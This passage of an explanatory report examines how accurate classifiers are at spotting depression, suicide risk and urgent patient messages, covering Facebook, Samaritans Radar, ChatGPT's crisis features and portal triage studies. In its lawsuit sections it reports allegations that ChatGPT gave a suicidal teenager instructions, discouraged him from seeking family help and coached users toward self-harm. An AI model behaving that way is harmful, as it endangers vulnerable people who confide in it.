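The three models classified 41% to 46% of the tweets correctly. Labeling every tweet "normal" would have been correct for 43.6% of them.

The platform, the meaning of the labels and the length of the posts all changed between training and testing, so the large loss can't be attributed to the platform alone. The Reddit comments and tweets had emotion labels, which the researchers converted into conditions, so that sadness became depression and anger became stress. A model that correctly classified a tweet about a sad film as not showing depression would be marked wrong. The training posts averaged 118 words, compared with 14 for the Reddit comments and 19 for the tweets. All three changes can happen together when people reuse a model they found online, and the results show how badly a model can then perform.

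Pall and Yadav tried to fix the models in two ways. Rescaling the models' probabilities removed 88% of the calibration error but left the AUC almost unchanged, so the models were no better at telling the categories apart. Further training on 625 labelled Reddit comments or 286 tweets raised the AUC by 0.216 on average. That is a large gain for a few days of labelling, though some of it may have come from the models learning the new meaning of the labels.

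Transfer sometimes works. *StressRoBERTa* (2025) describes a model given extra training on posts about depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. The model reached an F1 of 0.82 in detecting stress in tweets and 0.81 on a separate set of Reddit posts. Stress may be easier to detect because a reader can often see it in a single post, whereas a person's posts may never reveal a diagnosis.

The link between posting frequency and depression can also vary by platform. In a small study, *Predicting Depression From Language-Based Emotion Dynamics*, Facebook users with more severe depression posted more often (a correlation of 0.48), but Twitter users showed no significant link.

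### Facebook posts by Black and White Americans

Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, avoided proxy labels by asking people about their symptoms. They recruited 868 Americans who filled in the PHQ-9, a standard nine-question depression questionnaire, and shared their Facebook status updates. Half were Black and half were White, and the two groups had similar ages and the same proportion of women. The amount of text was also similar, with a median of about 12,600 words for Black participants and 14,300 for White participants, according to the supplement.

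Psychologists have long linked depression with frequent use of "I", "me" and "my", which they interpret as a sign of self-focus. White participants with higher depression scores used these words more, but Black participants' use of them was unrelated to their depression scores. Black participants used "I" more than White participants overall, whether or not they were depressed.

The researchers tested 23 groups of negative words and found the same split for five of them, including words about worthlessness, self-criticism and being an outsider. For the other 18, they found no significant difference by race. Concluding that depression leaves no trace in what Black people write would therefore be an overstatement.

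They then trained one model on White participants and another on Black participants, and tested each model on people from both groups who were left out of its training. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual depression scores, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 means no correlation.

| Trained on | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
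| White participants | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Black participants | 0.204 | 0.126 |

These correlations can be roughly converted to recall for comparison with other classifiers. Suppose a program flags the fifth of people with the highest predicted scores in order to find the fifth with the highest questionnaire scores. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the correlation of 0.39 for White participants gives a recall of about 38%, and the correlation of 0.13 for Black participants gives about 25%. Choosing people at random would give 20%. The model would therefore do little better than chance for Black participants, and would also miss about six in ten of the most depressed White participants.

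### Why more data from the same group may not help

When a classifier does badly on a group, adding training data from that group works if its depressed members express their depression in words the model hasn't seen often enough. But the model can only learn from differences between more and less depressed people. If both say "I" equally often, more posts won't help the model use that word to tell them apart.

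The second row of the table fits this explanation. If depressed Black participants had shared strong signals of their own, the model trained on them should have performed better than the one trained on White participants, but the two correlations are practically the same. However, each round of training used only about 350 people, which is too few to find signals that are weak or that only some people show. A much larger sample might reveal them.

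A marker that fails in one group can cause both false positives and false negatives. Because the Black participants used "I" more in general, a model that treats the word as a sign of depression will tend to score them too high and won't separate those who are depressed from those who aren't. Rai and colleagues report correlations rather than error rates at a threshold, so their results don't show which error would be more common.

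This matters even if nobody uses the program on individuals. Science News' *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts* reports that public health officials have been testing such programs to detect rises in depression across a population. Munmun De Choudhury, the senior author of the schizophrenia study, told the magazine that if the programs miss depression in Black people, "there are profound public health implications". A comparison between a mostly Black and a mostly White district could be wrong no matter how many posts it included. Correcting the totals would require knowing the program's recall and specificity for each group.

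### Other explanations for the gap

The main result is unlikely to be due to chance. With 434 people in each group, the difference between 0.392 and 0.132 is about four standard errors.

Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, found it odd that the model trained on Black participants did better on White participants (0.204) than on Black ones (0.126), since models normally do best on people like those they were trained on. Wang argued that this cast doubt on the validity of the results, especially since the original paper didn't give the sizes of the training and test sets. However, the published p-values are what one would expect if each test covered all 434 people in a group, and with groups of that size, the gap could easily be due to chance.

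The questionnaire could also be at fault, although Rai and colleagues cite two studies which found that the PHQ-9 measures depression the same way across racial groups. But *Positive and Negative Affect More Concurrent among Blacks than Whites*, which looks at mood measures more generally, found that positive and negative feelings are related differently in Black and White Americans, and argues that this biases comparisons between the two groups.

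A bias that raised or lowered every Black participant's PHQ-9 score by the same amount would not change the correlations within the group. Only extra random error would lower them. Such error reduces a correlation in proportion to the square root of the questionnaire's reliability, so the PHQ-9 would have to be about one ninth as reliable for Black participants to account for the whole gap.

Self-presentation is a more plausible explanation. De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, points out that Facebook posts are highly public and that many people hide their feelings there for fear of being judged. Black people who also face racism may have more reason to keep a mental illness for private conversations. The study can't rule this out, because it looked only at Facebook posts. Whether the signs don't exist or people keep them private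 makes little difference for classifying public posts, but it would matter a great deal for therapy transcripts or text messages, where the signs might be present.

Women made up 76% of the study's participants, so only about 100 participants were Black men. Rai and colleagues adjusted for gender but did not publish separate prediction scores for men and women. They recorded race but not dialect, so the study doesn't show whether features of African American English made the models less accurate. De Freitas adds that Black Americans differ widely in education, income and cultural identity.

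Proxy labels could make the racial gap worse. In UK Biobank, researchers identified a history of depression in 24.1% of White participants but only 15.1% of Black participants. Part of this difference may be real. But if the true rate were 24.1% in both groups, about one in ten Black participants without an identified history would actually have one. A dataset built from announced diagnoses would label such people as controls, training the classifier to treat the way they write as a sign of good health.

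### Newer models and other languages

Wang and De Freitas both argue that Rai and colleagues used weak models. The study tested one model based on word counts and another that used BERT to turn posts into numbers for a separate prediction step, without training BERT itself on the task. The BERT version did worse than word counts in all four combinations of training and test group, with a correlation of 0.058 when trained and tested on Black participants. Wang recommends training BERT or a stronger related model directly on the task. De Freitas suggests that LLMs might interpret posts by Black users better because they were probably trained on more of them, whereas BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia.

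Neither of them tested whether a better model would narrow the gap. It would if depressed Black users write differently in ways that word counts miss, such as irony or an indirect reference to not getting out of bed, but it can't recover what people decided not to post. De Freitas also reports that many mental health apps respond less appropriately to vague statements of distress than to explicit ones, and an LLM would need to handle indirect wording better than word counts do. Running a current LLM on the same 868 archives and scoring it against the same questionnaires would answer the question much more clearly than the argument has so far.

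The word "I" is not a dependable sign of depression in other languages either. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no significant link between first-person pronouns and the severity of depression in Korean speech. Korean speakers often drop the subject of a sentence, which leaves fewer pronouns to count. The patients all had bipolar disorder, which may also have affected the result. *Depression across cultures and linguistic identities* found that patients with major depression in Romania used "we" forms more often than "I" forms. Chinese students fitted the English pattern better. In *Language Use in Chinese University Students With Depressive Symptoms*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that students with depressive symptoms used "I" more when they recalled a bad memory, but did not report the same for good memories.

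## Flagging suicide risk in posts and chatbot conversations

Researchers mostly used the depression classifiers to compare groups, so a wrong score rarely affected the person it described. Charities and technology companies, by contrast, flag suicide risk so they can act on it. A flag can lead to someone being shown a helpline number, a friend getting an email or the police visiting the person's home.

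### Samaritans Radar

On 29 October 2014, the British suicide-prevention charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, a free add-on for Twitter. It checked the public tweets of everyone a subscriber followed against a list of keywords and phrases. When a tweet matched, the subscriber received an email with a link to it and advice on how to offer support.

The Samaritans Radar app looked for tweets containing phrases such as "hate myself", "help me" and "tired of being alone", according to the BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app*. Cardiff University researchers, who described their work on PsyPost, took some of the phrases from websites where people express suicidal thoughts. After tests with 300 young people, the developers changed the list to remove some false positives. But a phrase list can't account for context, and Engadget's *Why Samaritans' app to spot depressed tweets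 does more harm than good* (2014) pointed out that song lyrics and film quotes could set off an alert. Some Twitter users mocked the app. In one tweet reproduced by Digiday, the writer was making a smooth jazz mixtape and thought they might "end it all" with a particular saxophonist.

By 2 November, 3,000 people had signed up and the app was tracking 1.64 million accounts, or nearly 550 per subscriber. Samaritans had not told the account holders or asked for their consent.

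The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) looked into the app and sent the charity its conclusions in a letter, published in full on the blog Information Rights and Wrongs (*ICO*, 2015). In the letter, the ICO mentioned media reports that only 4% of the alerts were genuine, which would mean 24 false alarms for each genuine one. It didn't explain how anyone had decided which alerts were genuine, so the figure is rough at best, though plausible for so rare a category.

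In its launch statement, Samaritans cited a 2013 study that found an association between the rate of tweets by people who seemed at risk and suicide rates. Such a correlation may help health officials compare regions, but it is weak support for emailing someone about one person's tweet.

Many of the objections were about harm to users rather than accuracy. People with mental health problems told the charity that they would censor their tweets, and so lose a place where they had found support. Others worried about who would receive the alerts, since subscribers could get emails about anyone they followed. A petition warned that stalkers and bullies could learn when their targets were "especially down". A better phrase list would have made this problem worse, because abusers could have relied on the alerts more.

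Samaritans argued that it was not legally responsible for the data and that the tweets were public. The ICO rejected both arguments. The charity had decided how and why the app processed personal data, some of which probably concerned mental health, and it had to treat people fairly even when using information they had made public. The ICO added that an email from Samaritans carries more weight than the original tweet. It concluded that the app had risked causing distress and was "unlikely to be compliant with the Data Protection Act".

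By then Samaritans had already suspended the app, on 7 November, nine days after its launch. The charity apologised, deleted the data and closed Radar permanently in March 2015. The ICO knew of no complaint showing that the app had harmed anyone while it was running.

### How Facebook scored posts

Facebook began using machine learning to look for suicide risk in 2017, after several people had broadcast their suicides on its live video service. Before that, it had relied on users to report worrying posts.

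Facebook's *Under the hood* (2018) explains how the system worked. The engineers started with keywords, but these also matched exaggerated complaints, such as people saying they have so much homework they want to kill themselves. They then trained a classifier on posts that users had reported and the decisions Facebook's reviewers had made about them. The first version split each post into short runs of words and gave each run a positive weight if it was more common in posts that reviewers had judged suicidal, or a negative weight if it was more common in the others.

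Facebook used one program to score the post and another to score the comments under it, because worried friends write things like "Tell me where you are". A third program combined these scores with details such as the time of day, and posts that scored above a threshold went to a human reviewer. Facebook later added neural networks and ran a mix of classifiers to maximise recall.

*How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) reports that early versions of Facebook's classifier sent reviewers too many false positives to be useful. The team improved it mainly by replacing the ordinary posts used as negative training examples with posts that users had reported as suicidal but reviewers had judged harmless, many of them complaints about homework. The classifier could then learn to distinguish suicidal posts from harmless ones that share most of their vocabulary.

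These were proxy labels, though, based on a reviewer's opinion of a post. They also came from posts that someone had reported, while Facebook most wanted to find posts that no one reports. Because worried comments raised a post's score, the system may have been worse at finding people whose friends didn't reply.

Reviewers could show the writer a list of helplines and other support, or call local emergency services if the danger seemed immediate. Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) announced that the company would extend the system beyond the United States, but not to the European Union. The New York Times' *In Screening for Suicide Risk, Facebook Takes On Tricky Public Health Role* (2018) attributes the exception to EU data protection laws. Users elsewhere could opt out only by no longer posting or by deleting their accounts.

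### What Facebook published about accuracy

In March 2017, a Facebook product manager said the company's AI was "more accurate" than user reports, according to the World Economic Forum's *Facebook is using machine learning to prevent suicide* (2017). MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018) reports that the company was still refusing to release an accuracy rate by November 2018. Facebook's head of safety, Antigone Davis, argued that too much detail could let people "play games with the system". That is a reason to keep the trigger phrases secret, but not to withhold a precision figure, which wouldn't help anyone evade detection.

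Facebook reported that, over the previous year, its AI had led it to contact emergency services about 3,500 times, or roughly ten times a day. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, described these as people "who needed help". But Facebook told The New York Times that, for privacy reasons, it didn't track what happened after its calls to the police. It therefore couldn't know how many of the 3,500 had needed help, or calculate precision for the most serious action it took.

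The New York Times obtained four police reports, which are among the few public records of outcomes. In Rock Hill, South Carolina, Facebook gave police the phone coordinates of a man streaming a suicide attempt, and officers found him alive. Two people had also called about him but couldn't say where he was. In Mashpee, Massachusetts, Facebook called almost an hour after another police department had raised the alarm, and the man was already dead. In Macon, Georgia, officers had reached a teenager before Facebook called.

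The fourth case is harder to classify. A woman in Ohio had posted that she was walking home and would kill herself when she got there. When an officer found her, she denied having suicidal thoughts. He told her that she had to go to the hospital, voluntarily or in custody, and drove her there. She may not have meant what she wrote, or she may have meant it and denied it to avoid the hospital. Even a company that tracked outcomes would struggle to decide whether this was a true positive.

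Four cases are too few to establish an error rate, and the reports don't separate posts that the software found from posts that users reported. People also raise false alarms without any software. The Ringer's *The New Era of Suicide Prevention* (2017) describes how Alicia Raimundo posted song lyrics on Facebook and an acquaintance reported them as suicidal. Police came to her hotel room in New York, removed her sharp objects and stayed for two hours. She had attempted suicide years earlier but wasn't struggling that day.

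### Suicidal conversations with ChatGPT

A chatbot replies to the person at risk, so a missed sign can lead to a harmful answer as well as a lack of help. Meta's *Suicide prevention* describes training the company's chatbots to recognise suicidal thoughts and direct users to helplines. OpenAI has published more figures than Facebook did. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05% of messages. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) used this data to estimate that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with the chatbot.

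OpenAI warned that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations could change the figures considerably. If a classifier has a recall of 90%, misjudging its specificity by 0.05 percentage points would change a prevalence estimate of 0.15% by more than a third.

The same post reports how well ChatGPT responded. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader rated 91% of the new GPT-5 model's responses as compliant with OpenAI's guidelines, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to cause failures, so the 9% of responses that the grader failed can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT responds badly to suicidal users in general.

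The clinicians agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of responses across the mental health topics they graded. If each of them approved of about half the responses, kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54, so what counted as a good response was often debatable. More importantly, these grades measure what ChatGPT wrote in conversations that OpenAI already knew were about suicide, not how many such conversations its classifiers miss in everyday use or whether the people in them were better off afterwards.

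### How many people would be flagged wrongly

OpenAI says in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall, but it gives no figures for either. The table therefore uses assumed values for recall and specificity, and OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

| Threshold | Assumed recall | Assumed specificity | Flagged rightly | Flagged wrongly | Missed | Wrong flags per right one |
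|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 99.9% | 900 | 999 | 600 | 1.1 |
| Medium | 90% | 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 150 | 7.4 |
| Low | 95% | 97% | 1,425 | 29,955 | 75 | 21 |

At the medium threshold, precision is (0.90 × 0.0015) / (0.90 × 0.0015 + 0.01 × 0.9985), or about 12%. The classifier wrongly flags more than seven people for each one it flags correctly, even though its specificity of 99% would be excellent for most of the classifiers described so far.

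Human review can remove many of these errors. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags and reject 95% of the wrong ones. At the medium threshold, 1,215 correct flags and about 500 wrong ones would remain, raising precision to 71%. But reviewers would have to read more than 11,000 conversations a week for every million users. The same ambiguous wording that causes the software's errors may also mislead reviewers, who would then catch fewer of them.

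Even when a classifier flags someone correctly, that person is usually not about to die. Card put the number of suicides in the United States at nearly 45,000 a year, or about 2.7 per million people each week. If ChatGPT users die by suicide at a similar rate, a perfect classifier for OpenAI's category would flag more than 500 people for each one who died that week. Many of the others may still need help, and suicide attempts are far more common than deaths, but this ratio is a reason for caution about treating every correct flag as an emergency.

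### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

In September 2025 OpenAI introduced alerts for parents who had linked their account to a teenager's. In *Introducing parental controls*, OpenAI acknowledged that the system might sometimes raise an alarm when there was no real danger. The company was also working out when to contact emergency services. Fox News reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would be "very reasonable" to call the authorities if a minor was seriously suicidal and the company couldn't reach the parents. He acknowledged that this would reduce privacy.

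Adults got a similar option in May 2026. A user can nominate one adult, who must accept the invitation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). If the software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and encourages the user to get in touch first. A small team then reviews the case, aiming to do so within an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up, without quotes from the conversation. OpenAI cautions that a notification "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing".

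This design avoids several faults of Samaritans Radar, whose subscribers chose whom to monitor. ChatGPT users choose who will be alerted about them and know in advance that an alert is possible. But Trusted Contact does nothing for people who haven't set it up. NPR found in September 2026 that ChatGPT didn't mention the feature to a new user creating an account. When asked about it, the chatbot's voice version at first suggested that the user was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was "good" but gave no number. The company doesn't seem to have published how many notifications it has sent or how many were false alarms, so outsiders can't estimate the precision of the alerts.

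OpenAI has also started looking for signs of risk across several conversations. This could identify someone at risk who never writes anything alarming in a single message, but a label based on old conversations can go out of date, as a label marking someone as pregnant does. OpenAI consulted mental health experts on how long earlier context should remain relevant.

### Missed cases and lawsuits

The best-known lawsuit concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025. He first used ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it, telling it "You're my only friend", according to chat transcripts from his family (quoted in Tuquero, 2025). His parents sued OpenAI, and his father was among the parents who testified before Congress (O'Brien, 2025).

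The suit alleges that ChatGPT gave Adam instructions and discouraged him from seeking his family's help. According to Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people"*, it also alleges that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but did not intervene. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death. If the allegation about the flags is correct, a classifier with better recall would not have been enough, because the system had already detected the risk hundreds of times.

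Classifiers also miss serious content. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most*, published shortly after the suit became public, that ChatGPT had sometimes shown content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious the content was. OpenAI said it was adjusting the thresholds.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a medical version of its chatbot, in January 2026. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, found that it sometimes referred people to a crisis line in lower-risk scenarios but failed to do so in others where the person discussed suicidal thoughts, Fox News reported. Lowering the threshold for a referral would produce more referrals in the serious cases but also more in the mild ones, so fixing both errors requires better underlying scores.

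On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the suits rely on consumer protection laws. Florida had sued in June, and OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits.

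OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It also said it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. No court has yet ruled on the eight states' claims. The allegations are mostly about what ChatGPT wrote, but they put pressure on OpenAI to intervene sooner. OpenAI faces no comparable group of lawsuits over false alarms.

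### Missed deaths and unwanted alarms

Those who favour a low threshold argue that a false alarm may lead to an awkward conversation, but a missed case may lead to a death. OpenAI gave this reason for alerting parents, writing that "it's better to act" than to stay silent. Facebook likewise told The New York Times that it had decided to err on the side of offering help quickly. Halsband (2022) argues for AI-based suicide prevention on social media from the duty to do good, and recommends that public and private institutions collaborate on it. The rescue in Rock Hill is a good example of help that a platform can give and a worried friend cannot.

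Marks, a doctor and legal scholar, stresses the danger of false alarms. They can lead to needless confinement or a violent encounter with police, and he argues that they can even increase the risk of suicide. He considers Facebook's programme a form of medical practice and wants regulators to require evidence that it is safe and effective. Some of the experts The New York Times interviewed shared his fears about police visits.

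On the table's assumed figures, going from the high to the medium threshold finds 450 more people at risk and adds almost 9,000 wrong flags, or 20 for each extra person found. Going from medium to low finds only 75 more people and adds about 20,000 wrong flags, or 266 for each. The first change is worthwhile if the harm of a wrong flag is less than a twentieth of the benefit of finding someone at risk. That is almost certainly true if a flag only puts a helpline number on the screen, and in that case the low threshold might be justified too. If a flag leads to a police visit, even the medium threshold might not be justified, because some of the 20 people wrongly flagged could end up in hospital against their will.

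People who argue that a missed case may be a death also tend to overstate what a correct flag achieves. Most people flagged would have survived the week anyway, and an alert doesn't always lead to effective help. Direct evidence that these alerts save lives is hard to find. The nearest example in The New York Times' report is a US Department of Veterans Affairs programme, in which patients rated high-risk by software had fewer deaths overall than veterans outside the programme. But those results were preliminary, the software used medical records instead of posts, and the department offered appointments rather than sending police.

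False alarms can also cause missed cases if they lead people to stop writing about how they feel. If the medium threshold led a third of those at risk to stay silent, the classifier would find 90% of the remaining 1,000, or 900 people. The high threshold would also find 900, with a tenth of the false alarms, if it silenced nobody. Nobody seems to have measured how many people fall silent. Users told Samaritans that they would, and Marks expected the same on Facebook, but people's predictions about their own behavior are weak evidence of what they will do.

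A single threshold for every action is therefore hard to defend, and calling the police should also require a human decision. Both companies grade their responses to some extent, but outsiders can't judge whether the thresholds are sensible without published error rates. One overall rate wouldn't be enough, since a classifier may miss more cases in groups whose posts contain fewer of the expected signs.

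Letting people choose who receives an alert reduces the harm of a false one. Psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention organisation, told NPR that people in her focus groups liked the idea of naming someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. The participants had experienced suicidal thoughts and already belonged to support groups. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others. Some of those most at risk may therefore never name a contact, so no one will be alerted even if the classifier flags them.

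## Sorting the messages patients send to their clinics

People who write to their clinic are writing to someone who can help them and has a duty to reply. In the United States, many of them use a patient portal, a website or app linked to their medical record. Fierce Healthcare's *Patient portal messages doubled since 2020, study finds* reports that patients sent an average of 2.2 portal messages a year in early 2020 and 5.4 by late 2025, with no matching fall in clinic visits.

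A classifier for these messages has some advantages over one for public posts because the clinic knows who wrote each message. The program doesn't have to infer from the wording whether the writer is pregnant or takes a certain drug, and staff can check the record or phone the patient. Most messages are routine, such as questions about a prescription or a form. But each needs an answer, so an error that would hardly change a count of tweets can leave a patient waiting.

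Clinics also collect comments on questionnaires and feedback forms, where classification errors have much the same consequences as in public posts. *Classifying Patient Complaints Using Artificial Intelligence–Powered Large Language Models* compared three LLMs with trained human coders on 1,816 complaints from seven public clinics in Singapore. Because the complaints were anonymous, a wrong label could mislead the clinics about what goes wrong but was unlikely to delay anyone's treatment.

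### Reports of COVID-19 at Emory

In 2022, many patients who tested positive for COVID-19 at home told their doctors by portal message. Regulators had authorised antiviral pills only for use within five days of first symptoms, so a patient whose message went unread could lose the chance of treatment. *Use of Natural Language Processing of Patient-Initiated Electronic Health Record Messages* (Mermin-Bunnell, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes eCOV, a classifier that researchers at Emory University in Atlanta built to find such messages.

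Researchers had 187,217 messages that adult patients sent between 30 March and 1 September 2022. Clinicians labelled 14,537 of these, and the researchers trained DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, to sort messages into three categories. A model already trained on hospital notes did no better, because patients don't write like doctors.

| Category | Test messages | Recall | Precision |
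|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a positive test | 307 | 96% | 93% |
| Discusses COVID-19 without a positive test | 148 | 85% | 90% |
| Unrelated to COVID-19 | 2,452 | 100% | 100% |

eCOV therefore missed about 12 of the 307 positive reports. Mermin-Bunnell and colleagues describe the 2,907 test messages as new, but that number is exactly a fifth of 14,537, the share they had set aside for testing. The test may say little about messages from a later period or another hospital.

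Positive reports made up 10.6% of the test messages but only 1.6% of the full collection. That difference is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of the labelled messages as a random sample, although they counted only each patient's first report in the full collection. At the lower rate, with the same recall and a specificity of 99%, precision would be about 61%. That would still be good enough here, because a false alarm only means that someone opens an ordinary message early.

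A message that eCOV missed would have stayed in the ordinary inbox. Staff took an average of 6.1 hours to open messages from patients who received an antiviral and 8.2 hours to open those from untreated patients, so most patients whom eCOV missed would still have had time to start treatment. But some waits were much longer (the standard deviation for untreated patients was 19 hours), and the five days for starting treatment begin with the first symptom, so someone who writes on the fourth day has very little time left.

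Mermin-Bunnell and colleagues suggest that the eCOV classifier can speed up replies and get more patients treated, but they didn't test this. They analysed response times after the fact, without using eCOV to move any message up the queue. The treated patients were older and had more chronic illnesses, so staff may have had other reasons to prescribe for them. The strongest argument for the classifier is that 97.8% of the 3,048 patients who reported a positive test had no other structured entry for it in their records, so a search of the usual database fields would have missed their results.

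A later study did use a classifier to route messages. According to 2 Minute Medicine, the researchers trained it on 40,000 messages in five categories, one of them "urgent", and used it at four outpatient sites. Response times fell, and staff handled fewer messages.

### Kaiser Permanente's systems

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, has sorted messages automatically for several years. In Northern California, it trained its software on more than 20,000 messages labelled by nurses with experience in triage (deciding who needs attention first). Liu, Kaercher and colleagues (2024), in *Content of Patient Electronic Messages to Physicians in a Large Integrated System*, counted 4.7 million messages from April to August 2023. The software labelled 32.8% as concerning medications and 7.6%, or about 2,300 a day, as "emergent", meaning that someone should review them quickly.

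Regional staff, including medical assistants, pharmacists and physicians, resolved 31.9% of the messages they evaluated before they reached the patient's own doctor. This saves doctors a lot of time, but Liu and colleagues report how often the software applied each label, not how often it was right. The 7.6% of messages it flagged could include many false alarms, and even a small error rate among the other 4.35 million would mean thousands of missed emergencies.

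Kaiser's medical group in Southern California has published an accuracy figure for its own Smart Messaging Tool. TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster* describes an analysis of more than 3 million messages from the tool's first two years. The tool was right 81% of the time, while the urgency labels that patients chose were right 44% of the time. However, patients' labels are a weak standard of comparison, and the 81% is not the tool's recall for urgent messages. The developers deliberately accepted more false positives for urgent messages, which lowered the tool's conventional scores.

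After the tool was introduced, the delay before clinicians read high-acuity messages (those about serious problems) fell from 22 hours to five, according to The Permanente Federation's *How an AI-powered messaging tool puts patient safety to the top*. The medical group also set up a central hub of clinicians to answer messages, so the drop can't be attributed to the classifier alone. Khang Nguyen, a senior physician there, said the group had found no financial return and defended the tool on grounds of patient safety.

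According to Duke University's health innovation institute (DIHI), staff using a similar tool in the university's health system report that average turnaround has dropped from about three days to one.

### Hazards that language models missed

LLMs could in principle judge urgency without thousands of labelled examples. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on 2,000 real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians read each message without seeing any program's answer and decided whether it described a hazard, such as an overdose, a heart problem or a mental health crisis. They found hazards in 165 messages (8.2%), and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.82.

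The researchers told the LLMs to put safety first and to escalate when in doubt. They also tested the models on 41 messages that physicians had made up, 27 of which described hazards.

| Program | Hazards found, real messages | Recall, real | Specificity, real | Recall, made-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 53 of 165 | 32% | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 of 165 | 30% | 87% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 165 | 2% | 99.5% | 30% |

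The models missed 68% to 98% of the hazards in real messages. Giving each model eight labelled examples similar to the message raised recall on made-up messages to 100% for both GPT-5.5 and Claude, but lowered it on real messages to 26% and 22% respectively. A clinic that had tested the models only on made-up messages would have dangerously overestimated how many real hazards they catch.

Older methods instead flagged too many harmless messages. A simple word-based classifier caught 97% of the hazards, but it flagged more than 90% of all messages. At a stricter threshold it caught 85.5% and flagged 73%, which is only modestly better than choosing 73% of the messages at random. None of the single programs or the hundreds of combinations the researchers tried reached 80% in both recall and specificity.

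Basu and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to the way these patients write. In a column, *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, Basu (2026) gives the example of a woman who says only that she is "just off". Colloquial wording was three times as common in the real messages as in the made-up ones. Basu and colleagues also blame abbreviations and unstated context, but by their own counts both were more common in the made-up messages, on which the models did well.

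It is also odd that physicians agreed so closely on a distinction that no program could learn from their labels. Perhaps recognising these hazards takes clinical experience that a few hundred training examples can't supply. Or the physicians may have had information beyond the text, whereas the programs were given one message at a time, without the record or the earlier conversation. Independent doctors could help settle this by reading the messages, but for privacy reasons the researchers share the text only on request.

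A hospital study had a very different result. In *Hospital-run AI rivals cloud models in flagging urgent portal messages*, Bruce (2026) reports that Mass General Brigham, a Boston-based hospital group, tested six models on 1,303 portal messages. GPT-5 missed none of the 134 urgent ones. With 134 cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, and perfect recall is useful only if the false alarms are manageable. GPT-5 is older than GPT-5.5, which missed two thirds of the Medicaid hazards, so better models can't explain the gap. Differences in the patients, the instructions and the definition of "urgent" are more likely reasons. In the same study, a model running on the hospital's own computers matched the cloud models, so a hospital could sort messages without sending them to an outside company.

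Neither result shows how well LLMs handle messages about pregnancy or side effects. The Medicaid hazards included obstetric emergencies, but the 165 hazards were spread over 20 categories, an average of about eight each. If a model caught four of eight, its true recall could be from about 22% to 78%. Kaiser's "medications" label doesn't separate a suspected side effect, which may be urgent, from a request for more tablets, which usually isn't.

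### The same symptoms in different words

An LLM's advice can also change when a patient describes the same problem differently. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite cases from Reddit, medical exams and other sources. Some versions swapped or removed the patient's gender, and others made the tone more colourful or more uncertain. Five LLMs and ten physicians then decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral.

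On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of physicians 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). Rewriting the cases in colourful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 percentage points and that of Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller Chinese model, by 16. For most of the models, changing the tone affected accuracy more than changing the gender. DeepSeek-R1-32B lost more than 12 points with every kind of rewrite, including the changes of gender.

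A rewrite can accidentally change the medical facts, for example by making a pain sound worse. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the majority of physicians gave the same answer before and after the rewrite. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average, Qwen 13.0 and DeepSeek 14.2, while MedGemma, a medical model from Google, lost only 1.3. The physicians' accuracy barely changed, largely because of how the researchers chose the cases. The models' losses are better evidence, because the researchers didn't use the models' answers to choose the cases.

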